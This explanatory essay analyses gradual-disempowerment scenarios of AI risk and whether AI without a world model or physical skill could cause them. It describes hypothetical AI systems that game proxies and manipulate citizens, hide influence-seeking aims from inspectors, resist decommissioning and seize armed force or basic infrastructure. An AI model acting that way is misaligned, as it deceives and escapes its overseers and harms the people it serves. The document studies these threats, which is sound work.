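# Gradual loss of human control to AI that has no physical skill

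## The accounts, the objection and the question between them

Gradual loss of human control is a family of AI safety scenarios in which people lose the ability to steer their society without any AI system attacking them. Companies, governments and individuals hand decisions to AI because they benefit from doing so. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but after enough of them people can no longer change course. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch described early versions, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the scenarios the name still in use. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) brought them to a general audience.

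One reply to warnings about AI, the *world-model objection*, is that today's systems have no "world model", an inner picture of how things work that would let them foresee results, and so cannot be dangerous general agents. The objection is aimed above all at large language models (programs that learn to predict text, like the ones behind ChatGPT). It has obvious force against accounts in which a machine outwits humanity, but its force against accounts in which people give control away is much less clear.

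### A company without robots

A hypothetical wholesaler of building materials lets an AI system set its prices, because its sales team updates them monthly while a rival's system updates its own hourly. The wholesaler's system also screens job applicants. When the legislature takes up a bill on automated pricing, the system drafts the company's submission and its letters to committee members. People still drive the trucks, load the pallets and repair the forklifts.

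Each of these hand-overs is *delegation*, which means letting an AI system make or shape a decision that a person made before. The definition includes shaping because a person can keep formal approval and still decide very little, as when a manager signs off on nine hundred prices in a morning. The system has no *physical competence*, the ability to perceive, plan and act reliably in the material world through robots or other machines, and it needs none to take over these decisions.

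Suppose a few thousand companies do the same, and the resulting prices, hiring and laws serve people badly. A culprit would be hard to find. The managers had good reasons for what they did. The systems may have been *aligned*, in the sense that they did what their users or developers intended. A company that held out would have lost customers to the ones that didn't. *Structural risk* is danger of this kind, which comes from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from any one person or machine.

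Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed the structural view because the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents left such cases out. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and all at once, which on one contested reading helped cause the war, even though the trains ran as their builders intended. A risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about as great as before. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, extend this to machines, adding that correcting one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm either. Their plan, written at Google DeepMind, does not cover structural risks, partly because the remedies often need new norms or institutions, which a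 developer can hardly create alone. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical so far.

*Gradual disempowerment* is the step-by-step loss of people's ability to influence the economy, culture and state as AI takes over the roles they filled. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this structural risk. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. The wholesaler's drivers might get a raise every year while this happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Both differ from *power concentration*, in which a few people gain control while the rest lose it. The wholesaler's owners could end up among the few who command the systems, or they could merely own shares in something they no longer direct.

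### The sudden story

In the older account of AI catastrophe, disaster comes quickly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of catastrophe "decisive" and traces it to two premises. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and instrumental convergence holds that very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips. It kills people so that they cannot turn it off, then uses their bodies as material. In a similar story, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine seizes the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Influence-seeking* is behaviour that tends to gain and keep power whatever the final goal,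 and the decisive story depends almost entirely on it. The machine has to anticipate and defeat human resistance, and it has to control matter on an enormous scale.

Gradual accounts don't need that adversary. Christiano's includes influence-seeking, but much of it concerns *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as reported crime for actual crime. In Kasirzadeh's own alternative, the related "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms, from manipulation to economic disruption, weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse, and economic output could rise throughout. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) groups the two together and objects that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

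### What a world model is

A *world model* is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. An agent that has one can plan or learn without trying everything out in the real environment (*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, 2026). *From Tokens to States* (2026) formally defines a world model as four items (S, A, T, ρ₀). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of available actions. The transition function T: S × A → P(S) takes a state and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state. ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. To plan, the agent starts from the present state, applies T repeatedly to predict the results of different sequences of actions, and compares those results before acting.

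For the wholesaler, a state might consist of stock levels, its own prices, its rivals' prices and the mood of its customers. An action is a price change, and T is what the system has learned about how orders respond. The definition includes nothing about gravity or solid objects.

People often use "world model" to mean a model of physics, which causes confusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the contents of a world model as dependent on the agent's domain, but also gives its goal as understanding causal relations in the laws of physics. A pricing system needs a model of buyers and competitors to meet the first standard, whereas the second requires a model of physical causes, such as what makes a pallet tip over.

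The formal definition is also very easy to satisfy. *From Tokens to States* shows that every language model of the usual kind fits it if the "state" is the text so far, the "action" is the next word or word fragment, and the "transition" is adding that fragment to the end. This is correct, but it can't be used to judge whether these models are dangerous, because the only world involved is a string of text. It is more useful to ask what a system models and how well. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) borrows a scale that runs from a "map", which captures a fixed layout, through an "orrery", which captures change over time, to a "simulator", which incorporates physical laws. Finding a map inside a language model is therefore not evidence that the model can foresee the results of a decision.

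### Three objections under one name

The *physical version* of the objection is that AI does not grasp the physical world. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to build another kind of AI. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he argues from the fact that fully self-driving cars, domestic robots and machines that can do what a house cat does do not yet exist. A child who sees someone knock a bottle off a table knows that it will fall and may splash, even if the child can't predict every droplet. On this view, a system that learned only from text has descriptions of falling bottles and not much else. LeCun grants that language models handle sequences of symbols well, and prices, applications and letters to legislators are such sequences.

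The *predictive version* is that AI cannot foresee the results of its actions, physical or otherwise. For example, the wholesaler's system might cut the price of cement by 8 percent and forecast next week's orders very well, but fail to foresee that two rivals will match the cut, that one of them will be bankrupt by spring, and that a regulator will then ask why. *WMLLM* (2026), a paper on AI agents for optimisation problems, summarises earlier benchmarks as showing that language models can predict well over short horizons, but that their consistency over long ones remains limited without extra structure or supervision. That limit may not last. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), training on records of actions and their outcomes can improve a language model's predictions of consequences.

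On the *coherence version*, what AI knows is a patchwork that fails in unfamiliar cases. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that leading models do at least as well as people at competition mathematics but lag behind them at telling the time. Nobody would expect a person to have that mix of abilities, so success on a hard problem is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Any single gap may close, but the objection concerns the pattern. The system in the wholesaler's office might rank applicants sensibly for two years, then reject everyone whose training college has changed its name. *From Word to World* (2025) bears on both this version and the predictive one. Its experiments showed that language models can simulate text-based environments, but how robustly they did so depended heavily on how well the training had covered the behaviour and situations in question.

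A reader can accept one version and reject the others. An actuary who has never been aboard a ship can price marine insurance, which suggests that prediction in one domain doesn't require hands-on experience of another. A defender of the physical version could answer that the actuary grew up among things that fall, float and break, and that all later reasoning depends on that experience. If so, anyone who accepts the physical version must also accept the other two. If not, a system could be excellent at predicting prices even if it were very bad at handling bottles.

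### No robots, or no world model?

To say that an account of catastrophe needs no robots is to say that it still holds if people do all the physical work. The claim that it needs no world model is different, and means that the account still holds if the AI predicts badly. It is easy to mistake an argument for one claim for an argument for the other.

A robot can work without a world model, and a system with no body can have one. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) describe an industrial arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arm follows a script and needs no world model to do this. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026) sets out a marketing system that has no body but models how customers differ, how they change over time and how they respond to interventions. Shah and colleagues define the advanced AI they are preparing for as performing "non-physical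 tasks" at the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults. Such a system might never move an object, but it could hardly perform at that level without predicting a great deal.

Showing that a gradual account needs no robots therefore answers at most the physical version of the objection, and leaves the predictive and coherence versions unanswered. Even the physical version can apply again later in the account, once somebody has to keep the power stations running.

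### Four steps and what each requires

Accounts of gradual loss can be divided into four steps, and the AI may need very different abilities for each. In the first, *adoption*, organisations begin to delegate work to AI. In *displacement*, people leave the affected roles, or keep the job title but stop making the decisions. The third step is *loss of the means of correction*, when votes, strikes, boycotts and knowing how to do a job by hand are no longer enough to reverse course. The last is *permanence*, when no later effort can restore control.

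For each step, we can ask what the AI must understand for it to happen, and whether people, machines or nobody does the physical work. Economies and states depend on people's work, taxes and obedience, which puts pressure on them to serve people. This pressure is called the *participation constraint*. Physical work matters to it because an economy that still needs drivers and electricians still depends on some people. The *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is a rough gauge of that dependence.

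| Step | What must the AI understand? | Who does the physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Enough to set better prices than the sales team, or only enough for the owners to believe that it does? | People, as before |
| Displacement | The whole job with its odd cases, or the part that managers measure? | People in the warehouse, while office staff go. Does that leave workers enough bargaining power? |
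| Loss of the means of correction | How to anticipate and defeat attempts at reversal, or nothing much, if staff forget how to do the work themselves? | If people, can they still stop the system by refusing? If machines, how capable must those be? |
| Permanence | Enough to keep a society running through decades of surprises? | People, machines, or nobody, in which case the data centres decay too |

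An account could be convincing about why people would adopt AI but not about why the loss of control would be permanent. Its assumptions could also change, from clumsy software in the early steps to very capable machines in the later ones. In that case, the argument that current AI is too limited would count against the early steps only if they needed more than current AI can do.

### Late 2026

AI is already advanced at work done on a computer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure models by how long a task would take a skilled person. They report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Stanford HAI's 2026 report puts the success rate of AI agents on Terminal-Bench, a test of real-world tasks, at 77.3 percent, up from 20 percent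 in 2025. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and models are weaker at judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

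Robots deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect underwater pipes, but Rivière and Denain found that handling objects outside simple, controlled settings is still mostly confined to the laboratory. The main bottleneck is getting robots to work with new objects and in new places. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives robots a success rate of 89.4 percent on a simulated manipulation benchmark and 12 percent on real household tasks. No general household robot exists, and Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that the public has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try. Start-ups have begun testing humanoids in homes, but experts told CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) that wider adoption would take years. At a trade fair in Wuzhen, China, in November, a robot dog could not demonstrate its ability to find lost objects because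 the crowd got in the way. 龚 (2026) reported in *居家机器人，何时进家门？* ("When will household robots come home?") that the industry there expected machines for fetching things, simple tidying and home patrols to reach ordinary households first, in three to five years.

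## Christiano and Critch: losing control through measurement and competition

Christiano and Critch published their accounts in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and neither was answering the world-model objection. They mention the abilities of their imagined AI mostly in passing, but how far the objection applies depends on those remarks. The abilities also grow as the stories go on.

### Getting what you measure

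In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world that uses AI broadly across its economy but has failed to align it. He rejects the picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. Part I of his story is about proxies, and Part II is about influence-seeking.

Part I uses the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for the action that the model predicts will win his vote. Both methods are powerful because the goal is easy to measure and the result arrives soon. Trial and error is no use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is only one election and that society would take decades to develop. Whoever helps Bob has to understand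 why a given action would be good for him.

Christiano also notes that it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions already favor goals they can measure. He argues that machine learning will strengthen this tendency because it can try an enormous number of strategies for improving any measurable result.

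The police are one of Christiano's clearest examples, though he describes only how it begins and ends. A city wants less crime. It can't observe all crime directly, so it counts complaints and asks residents how safe they feel. It then buys an AI system to plan patrols, sort incoming reports and write to the people who made them, and the vendor tunes the system to reduce complaints and raise the survey score. In the first year, the easiest way to do that is to stop some burglaries. Once the easy gains are gone, the system finds that a longer complaint form reduces complaints and a reassuring letter in the week of the survey raises the score. It can find these methods without any concept of cheating, because it tries variations and keeps whatever is followed by a better number. Christiano's example ends with a police force that creates a false sense of security, hides its failures, suppresses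 complaints, and coerces and manipulates citizens.

People notice the damage, and for a while they can repair it. The city bans the long form and starts counting hospital admissions for assault. But each repair makes the arrangement harder to follow, until no official can tell which new measure would be an improvement, and the city has AI choose the measures too. A system that chooses measures by trial and error needs its own score, perhaps public confidence in the police over five years, which is another proxy with a longer delay. Eventually, a large reform would worsen the numbers that millions of systems are working to improve, so their combined efforts push against it.

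The measurement problem has already occurred in police forces without any AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes CompStat, which US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which influences officers' pay and promotion. Cities became much safer at first, but then officers began to under-report crimes, and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders in order to look busy. One year, New York's official figures showed an 80 percent fall in crime, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they are weak evidence about the size of the gap. The example still illustrates that a proxy for crime can fail even when everyone involved understands what crime is.

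Christiano applies the same pattern elsewhere. Companies come to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Legislators pass laws that appear to solve problems, and voters can no longer see that they don't. Investors keep their shares and get richer, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money affects the world. This is a nearly pure case of relative disempowerment. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a while. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

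### How much Part I asks of the AI

Trial and error takes little understanding. A shop can send two versions of an email to a million customers and keep the one that sells more without having a theory of its customers. It needs a measurable result, quick feedback and the freedom to try things. The police system with its complaint form needs the same three things, and none of them involves a world model, physical or otherwise.

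A predictive model of Bob counts as a world model under the formal definition. The state is what Bob believes, the action is a message, and the transition function gives the chance that the message changes his mind. But the model covers only one person over a few weeks and includes nothing about solid objects. The physical version of the objection doesn't apply to it unless all reasoning about people depends on bodily experience. The predictive version applies only if AI can't forecast how people will react in the short run, and language models predict best over short horizons.

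In the coherence version, a police system with patchy knowledge will sooner or later meet a crime it doesn't recognise. Feedback repairs only the gaps that affect the number. If victims of a new kind of fraud complain, the vendor adjusts the system, but if they give up on the police, the system records a success. Patchy knowledge therefore makes proxy failure more likely, as long as the failures aren't noticeable enough for the city to drop the system.

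The end of Part I requires more capable AI. Christiano expects human reasoning to lose out to "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception" and AI to obstruct large reforms. A constitutional reform happens once, so no system can practise defeating it. It might still fail because thousands of systems each defend their own metric, much as departments in a ministry each resist cuts to their own budgets. That takes no foresight, but a determined legislature could overcome it by switching the systems off one at a time. To anticipate the reform and act together to stop it, the systems would need the long-range prediction that, according to the objection, they lack.

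### Why people might not take control back

Christiano did not fully explain why society would stay stuck, so Clarke proposed five mechanisms. Whoever gives up AI first loses ground to competitors. People who profit from the systems lobby to keep them. Honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong delays action. Society comes to depend on AI and loses the skills to replace it, for instance because most medical and law schools have closed. Finally, the AI systems may oppose correction.

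To illustrate dependence, Clarke imagines research showing that using electricity will eventually make the future worse. Some people would look for ways to modify the grid and others would try to undermine the research, but hardly anyone would switch off the power. Farming is one of his historical precedents, and it shows that people can come to depend on something that cannot plan. Early farmers were arguably less healthy than foragers, but their communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After some generations they had too many people to feed by hunting and had probably forgotten how to hunt well.

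Clarke's closest analogy is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had reason to trade land for guns, since the Musket Wars devastated tribes without them, and early trade made Māori better off. Around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The Māori lost control of their country to people who could plan and knew what they wanted, though a society can apparently also get stuck with a technology that has no aims.

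Much of this explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using bad AI. Abolishing video recommendations would be hard, but changing what they optimise is easier. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. If people can still find faults and retune the systems, competition, lobbying and disagreement delay fixes, but it isn't clear why the delay should last for centuries. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, commented on Clarke's post that dependence on AI and opposition by AI were his main reasons for expecting the loss to last.

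How strongly an AI would oppose reform depends on how general it is. In Clarke's example, a police system that only tries to reduce complaints before the end of the day might protect people better if they don't complain, but it won't campaign to change public opinion. A more general system could divide reformers or cut funding for research into AI that pursues what people really want. The narrow system fits the predictive objection's picture of current AI quite well, and people could probably correct it.

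Dependence also requires AI to be responsible for a very large share of the economy. Clarke takes Part I to assume a share so large that the economy can function without most people. An economy without capable robots still needs people to drive, build and repair. They can withhold that work, so the participation constraint still partly applies.

### Systems that seek influence

In Part II, Christiano turns to influence-seeking. Organisms, corrupt bureaucracies and companies obsessed with growth all show it, and they tend to spread unless something suppresses them. In training, AI developers search through a vast number of possible policies (rules for what to do in each situation) and keep the ones that score well. If progress continues, he argues, some of these policies will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach a goal. If influence would help one of them reach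 its goal, scoring well is a good way to gain it, because developers use high-scoring systems more widely. During training, such a policy looks the same as one that does what the developers intended.

Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He worries partly because many goals would favour influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that developers modify policies gradually, so they might arrive at a well-behaved one before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to be useful. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad criticises others' attempts to prove mathematically that AI will tend to seek power. Christiano's own argument is informal, and he offers no experiment to support it.

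Influence-seeking policies would be hard to remove. If developers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain it. Anyone trying to catch these systems has to know something they don't. Once AI can outthink its human supervisors, the supervision has to be automated too, and the automated supervisors come under the same pressure to seek influence.

For a long time the results are tolerable. The systems provide useful services, give reasonable policy advice and make money for their owners. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a police system starts seizing resources when officials try to decommission it. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. Then, during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, a few automated systems go wrong.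 Their failures worsen the shock and push other systems outside the conditions of their training. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. Once people can no longer recover from one, influence-seeking systems gain more by securing their position after the disaster than by cooperating with human institutions. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he again describes simultaneous failures across many systems rather than misbehavior by one.

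The AI systems' motive is a weak point in this argument. The systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a collapse, so they might police each other to prevent one.

The world-model objection is strongest against Part II. Christiano writes that the problem starts when developers search over policies that "understand the world well enough", and the influence-seekers' later behaviour depends on that understanding. They have to recognise that good scores lead to wider use, notice when someone is inspecting them, and judge when cooperation has stopped benefiting them. An AI that can't foresee the results of its actions can do none of this. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) states a similar dependence in the first of its six premises, which is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in Carlsmith's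 sense. Anyone who thinks that AI will still be unable to predict consequences by then can reject this premise without considering the other five.

If the coherence objection is right, the cascade itself is more likely to happen but less likely to be permanent. Much of the cascade comes from systems failing in unfamiliar conditions, which is how AI would fail under that objection. A society that had handed its banks, power grids and police to brittle software could go through most of Christiano's disaster without a single influence-seeking system. Survivors would then have many broken machines to replace, perhaps at terrible cost, but none would be sophisticated enough to resist removal.

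### Robot armies

Dylan Matthews summarised *What failure looks like* for Vox as a story in which people become irrelevant, and he took "influence" in Part II to mean skill at influencing people. Carl Shulman objected to both readings in the comments under the post. He wrote that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. In Shulman's view, every effective army would be robotic by that point, and AI would end up controlling or creating that military power. He also pointed out that by "influence" Christiano had meant something closer to natural selection. The systems that survive are those that tend to increase their power and numbers, which they can sometimes do by fighting people.

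Christiano agreed about Part II and wrote that he counts control of the military as a central example of influence. He still thought failure would come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier routes to failure than AI winning a war. For example, automated forces might ignore an order from military leaders.

He was more cautious about Part I. He didn't consider robot armies a short-term concern, because developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by having AI do things that it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. But he expected a robot takeover shortly afterwards, perhaps within about a year, because he expected progress to become explosively fast. He called the last sentence of Part I, which mentions humanity spreading through the stars, its most misleading.

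The popular reading of Part I as a catastrophe without robots therefore leaves out roughly the last year of Christiano's story. The mechanism in Part I may work with simple software, but his remark about videos shows that he was imagining something far more capable. An AI that can predict what a camera would record after each of its possible actions has a very good model of the physical world.

Shulman doubted that the halfway state would last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, but if they have lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. This matters for the idea of a long, comfortable decline because it implies that the outcome of the fourth step depends on the third.

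### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, explains the loss of control through competition, whereas Christiano explains it through measurement. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue regardless of which people or machines carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. By the same reasoning, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little if other companies carry on.

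The "production web" begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies turn it into management software that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and communications, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them and even resolve some conflicts. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. The most automated firms make deals faster and start to trade mainly with each other.

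Up to this point, people could be doing all the physical work, and the wholesaler of building materials could be one of the firms. Critch then adds companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies can operate without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of them, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

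Goods become so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that the companies are doing harm. The companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of their activities. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are well defended and everyone relies on them for basic needs. The companies gradually deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

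Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but to do that, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Competitive pressure works as a control loop because it rewards faster production, no matter who achieves it. Critch therefore wants to reduce this pressure as well as align the individual systems.

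A faster version of the story shows the physical requirements more clearly. Automated organisations first broker deals by email and buy computing power from human companies. Within the first year they commission mines, robots and fortified factories. They hire about 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's total, to build free houses with help from robots, and then replace the carpenters with more robots. Lethal drones visit some heads of state to encourage nuclear disarmament. In the second year, factories that build other factories begin to cover the Earth. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day.

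Robots in 2026 still fail at most household tasks. Without much better robots, only the first half of Critch's production web scenario could happen. Companies could still automate their management and move too fast for their regulators, but they couldn't become self-contained. They would still need miners, drivers and electricians, who would notice the effects on air and water while they could still stop work. The scenario would no longer end in extinction, and much of Critch's explanation of why nobody can stop the companies would no longer apply.

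The software needs considerable understanding even before the robots arrive. Running a staff, settling quarrels and negotiating with other firms are open-ended tasks, and gaps in the software's knowledge can lose a company money in any of them. A company whose software agreed to ruinous contracts would lose to one that kept its human managers. The competition that spreads capable software would also eliminate incapable software, unless every firm had bought the same product and made the same mistakes. A defender of the coherence version can therefore use Critch's control loop to argue against him.

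His "flash war" scenario requires much less of the AI. Two countries build systems that detect attacks and retaliate with total annihilation, and one system malfunctions. In a variant, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate, and a false alarm still kills everyone. A lack of understanding does not prevent disaster here, because a misreading causes the war. But the catastrophe is sudden rather than gradual, and it is caused by physical weapons.

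### Capable machines, incompetent people

In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Kendiukhov (2026) argues that writers on AI catastrophe assume too much competence, especially in people. Many seem to be persuading a sceptic who expects humanity to respond sensibly, so they need an AI brilliant enough to defeat a sensible response. Kendiukhov thinks the real response may be much worse. A ministry might order a laboratory to turn off its safety filters because they hurt industry. Developers might leave out an alignment technique because it adds 2 percent to costs. People might openly help a misaligned AI because they prefer its goals or make money from it. He credits Christiano and Critch with starting to explore such failures, but thinks neither treats them as a subject in their own right.

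The low competence in Kendiukhov's scenarios is mostly human, so he isn't arguing that a badly informed, clumsy AI would be enough. His AIs are slightly above human level in the relevant fields and can do new scientific work. In one sketch, they work with human sympathisers to develop a dangerous virus, slowly and partly in public. Such systems have a world model by any reasonable standard.

His argument does lower the requirements, however. An AI with open supporters needs less foresight than one that has to deceive everybody, which partly answers the predictive version of the objection. The supporters can also do the laboratory work, which is a good answer to the physical version.

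One commenter on the post suggested that AI's incompetence might also limit the damage, because AI research relies on chip factories, laboratories and working software. If AI became good at scams and at breaking into computers, but not at writing secure code, it could make the internet almost unusable and halt most chip production. Humanity would have to live with the damage but would survive, and the AI research that could lead to a worse disaster would lose the chips and software it needs.

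### What each story requires

The table compares the three main stories at each of the four steps from adoption to permanence. Kendiukhov's argument implies that AI needs less to get past human resistance, mainly at the third step, but it doesn't add another sequence of steps.

| Step | Christiano, Part I | Christiano, Part II | Critch's production web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A number to improve and quick feedback. People do the physical work. | Useful services from systems that understand the world well enough to hide their aims. | Software that gives better business advice than managers do. People do the physical work. |
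| Displacement | Good performance on the part of the job that someone measures. | Reliable work in companies, police forces, bureaucracies and armies. | Skill at running whole companies, then robots to replace the remaining workers. |
| Loss of the means of correction | Either human deskilling or AI that can foresee and obstruct reform. | The ability to outthink inspectors, and a crisis too large for people to handle. | Trade too fast for regulators to follow, and well-defended facilities that supply basic needs. |
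| Permanence | Unexplained without influence-seeking or a runaway advance in technology. | Influence-seeking systems that survive the crash, with control of armed force. | Mines, factories and power supplies that run without people. |

Part I gives the most plausible account of how people could start losing control to AI of limited understanding, while Part II explains most completely why they never regain it. Christiano connects the two, writing that entrenched influence-seekers could make the world of Part I much worse. But the combined story requires AI to improve a great deal along the way. A critic can accept that simple systems would spread through companies and police forces, yet deny that they would ever become able to resist people who wanted to remove them.

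## Kulveit and co-authors: institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how people could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever resisted removal. They start from the participation constraint, the pressure on institutions to serve the people they depend on. If machines could supply what people supply now, people would lose the power to insist on decent treatment, whatever the machines' goals. The paper appeared in January 2025, and a shorter version, *Position* (2025), followed in July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

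### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues first claim that economies, cultures and states today mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will. They call such institutions "fairly aligned", which doesn't mean just or ethical. They then claim that people keep institutions aligned both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because institutions depend on their work and thought. The unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

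The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which is that if institutions rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results can drift away from what people want. The fourth is that where a market already rewards something harmful, AI may collect the reward more efficiently than people did, much as in Christiano's police example. The fifth is that failures spread, since a company can use its money to change the law and then use the law to make more money. The last is that if several institutions drift at once, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps to keep themselves alive.

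This account requires AI that can do the work, but the AI doesn't need aims of its own or the ability to hide them, as it does in Part II of Christiano's story.

### What people supply

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. It reaches customers because farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas all find the work worth doing, and customers can pay for it mainly because they earn money from their own jobs. Since people are on both sides of most transactions, they have some power over them. They can strike, boycott a company or refuse to work in an industry they despise. If AI could do the jobs, a disreputable company could use software instead of staff, strikes would be less disruptive, and people without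 wages would have less to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory to analyze culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all needed people to adopt them and pass them on. This limits how destructive an idea can become, since a sect that starves its members eventually dies out, though the history of religious war suggests that the limit is loose. If machines came to write, circulate and consume most material, an idea could spread widely even while ruining the people who held it.

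Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The episode did little harm. It is only weak evidence for culture without human hosts, because people posted the conversations out of fascination with Sydney.

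States need taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made governments more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, they write, autocrats' investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even a dictator needs security staff, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

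Being needed protects workers only if they can withhold what others need from them. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them appallingly. People can also be treated well when their work isn't needed. Governments, for example, pay pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote. A defender of the argument could reply that votes matter only as long as soldiers and officials respect the result, and that AI would make governments less dependent on them. If so, the participation constraint depends more on who enforces decisions than on who earns wages.

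### Why institutions would adopt AI anyway

Competition between companies is the most familiar pressure, and Critch had already described it. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy software instead of training a new employee for years, and that employers face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions that don't apply to software. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to take over court interpreting within ten years, fewer of them train as interpreters, so the courts run short and have more reason to buy the software. The expectation alone causes this, even if the software interprets badly, and the courts may not discover its flaws until they have few interpreters left.

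In culture, AI often appeals to people for personal reasons, such as a chatbot's unlimited patience, which few friends can match. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI for stories, songs and pictures, even though it can't always match the best human work, because it is cheap and can tailor the result to each user. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it miss more. People also need time to learn to recognise new kinds of manipulation, as they did with spam.

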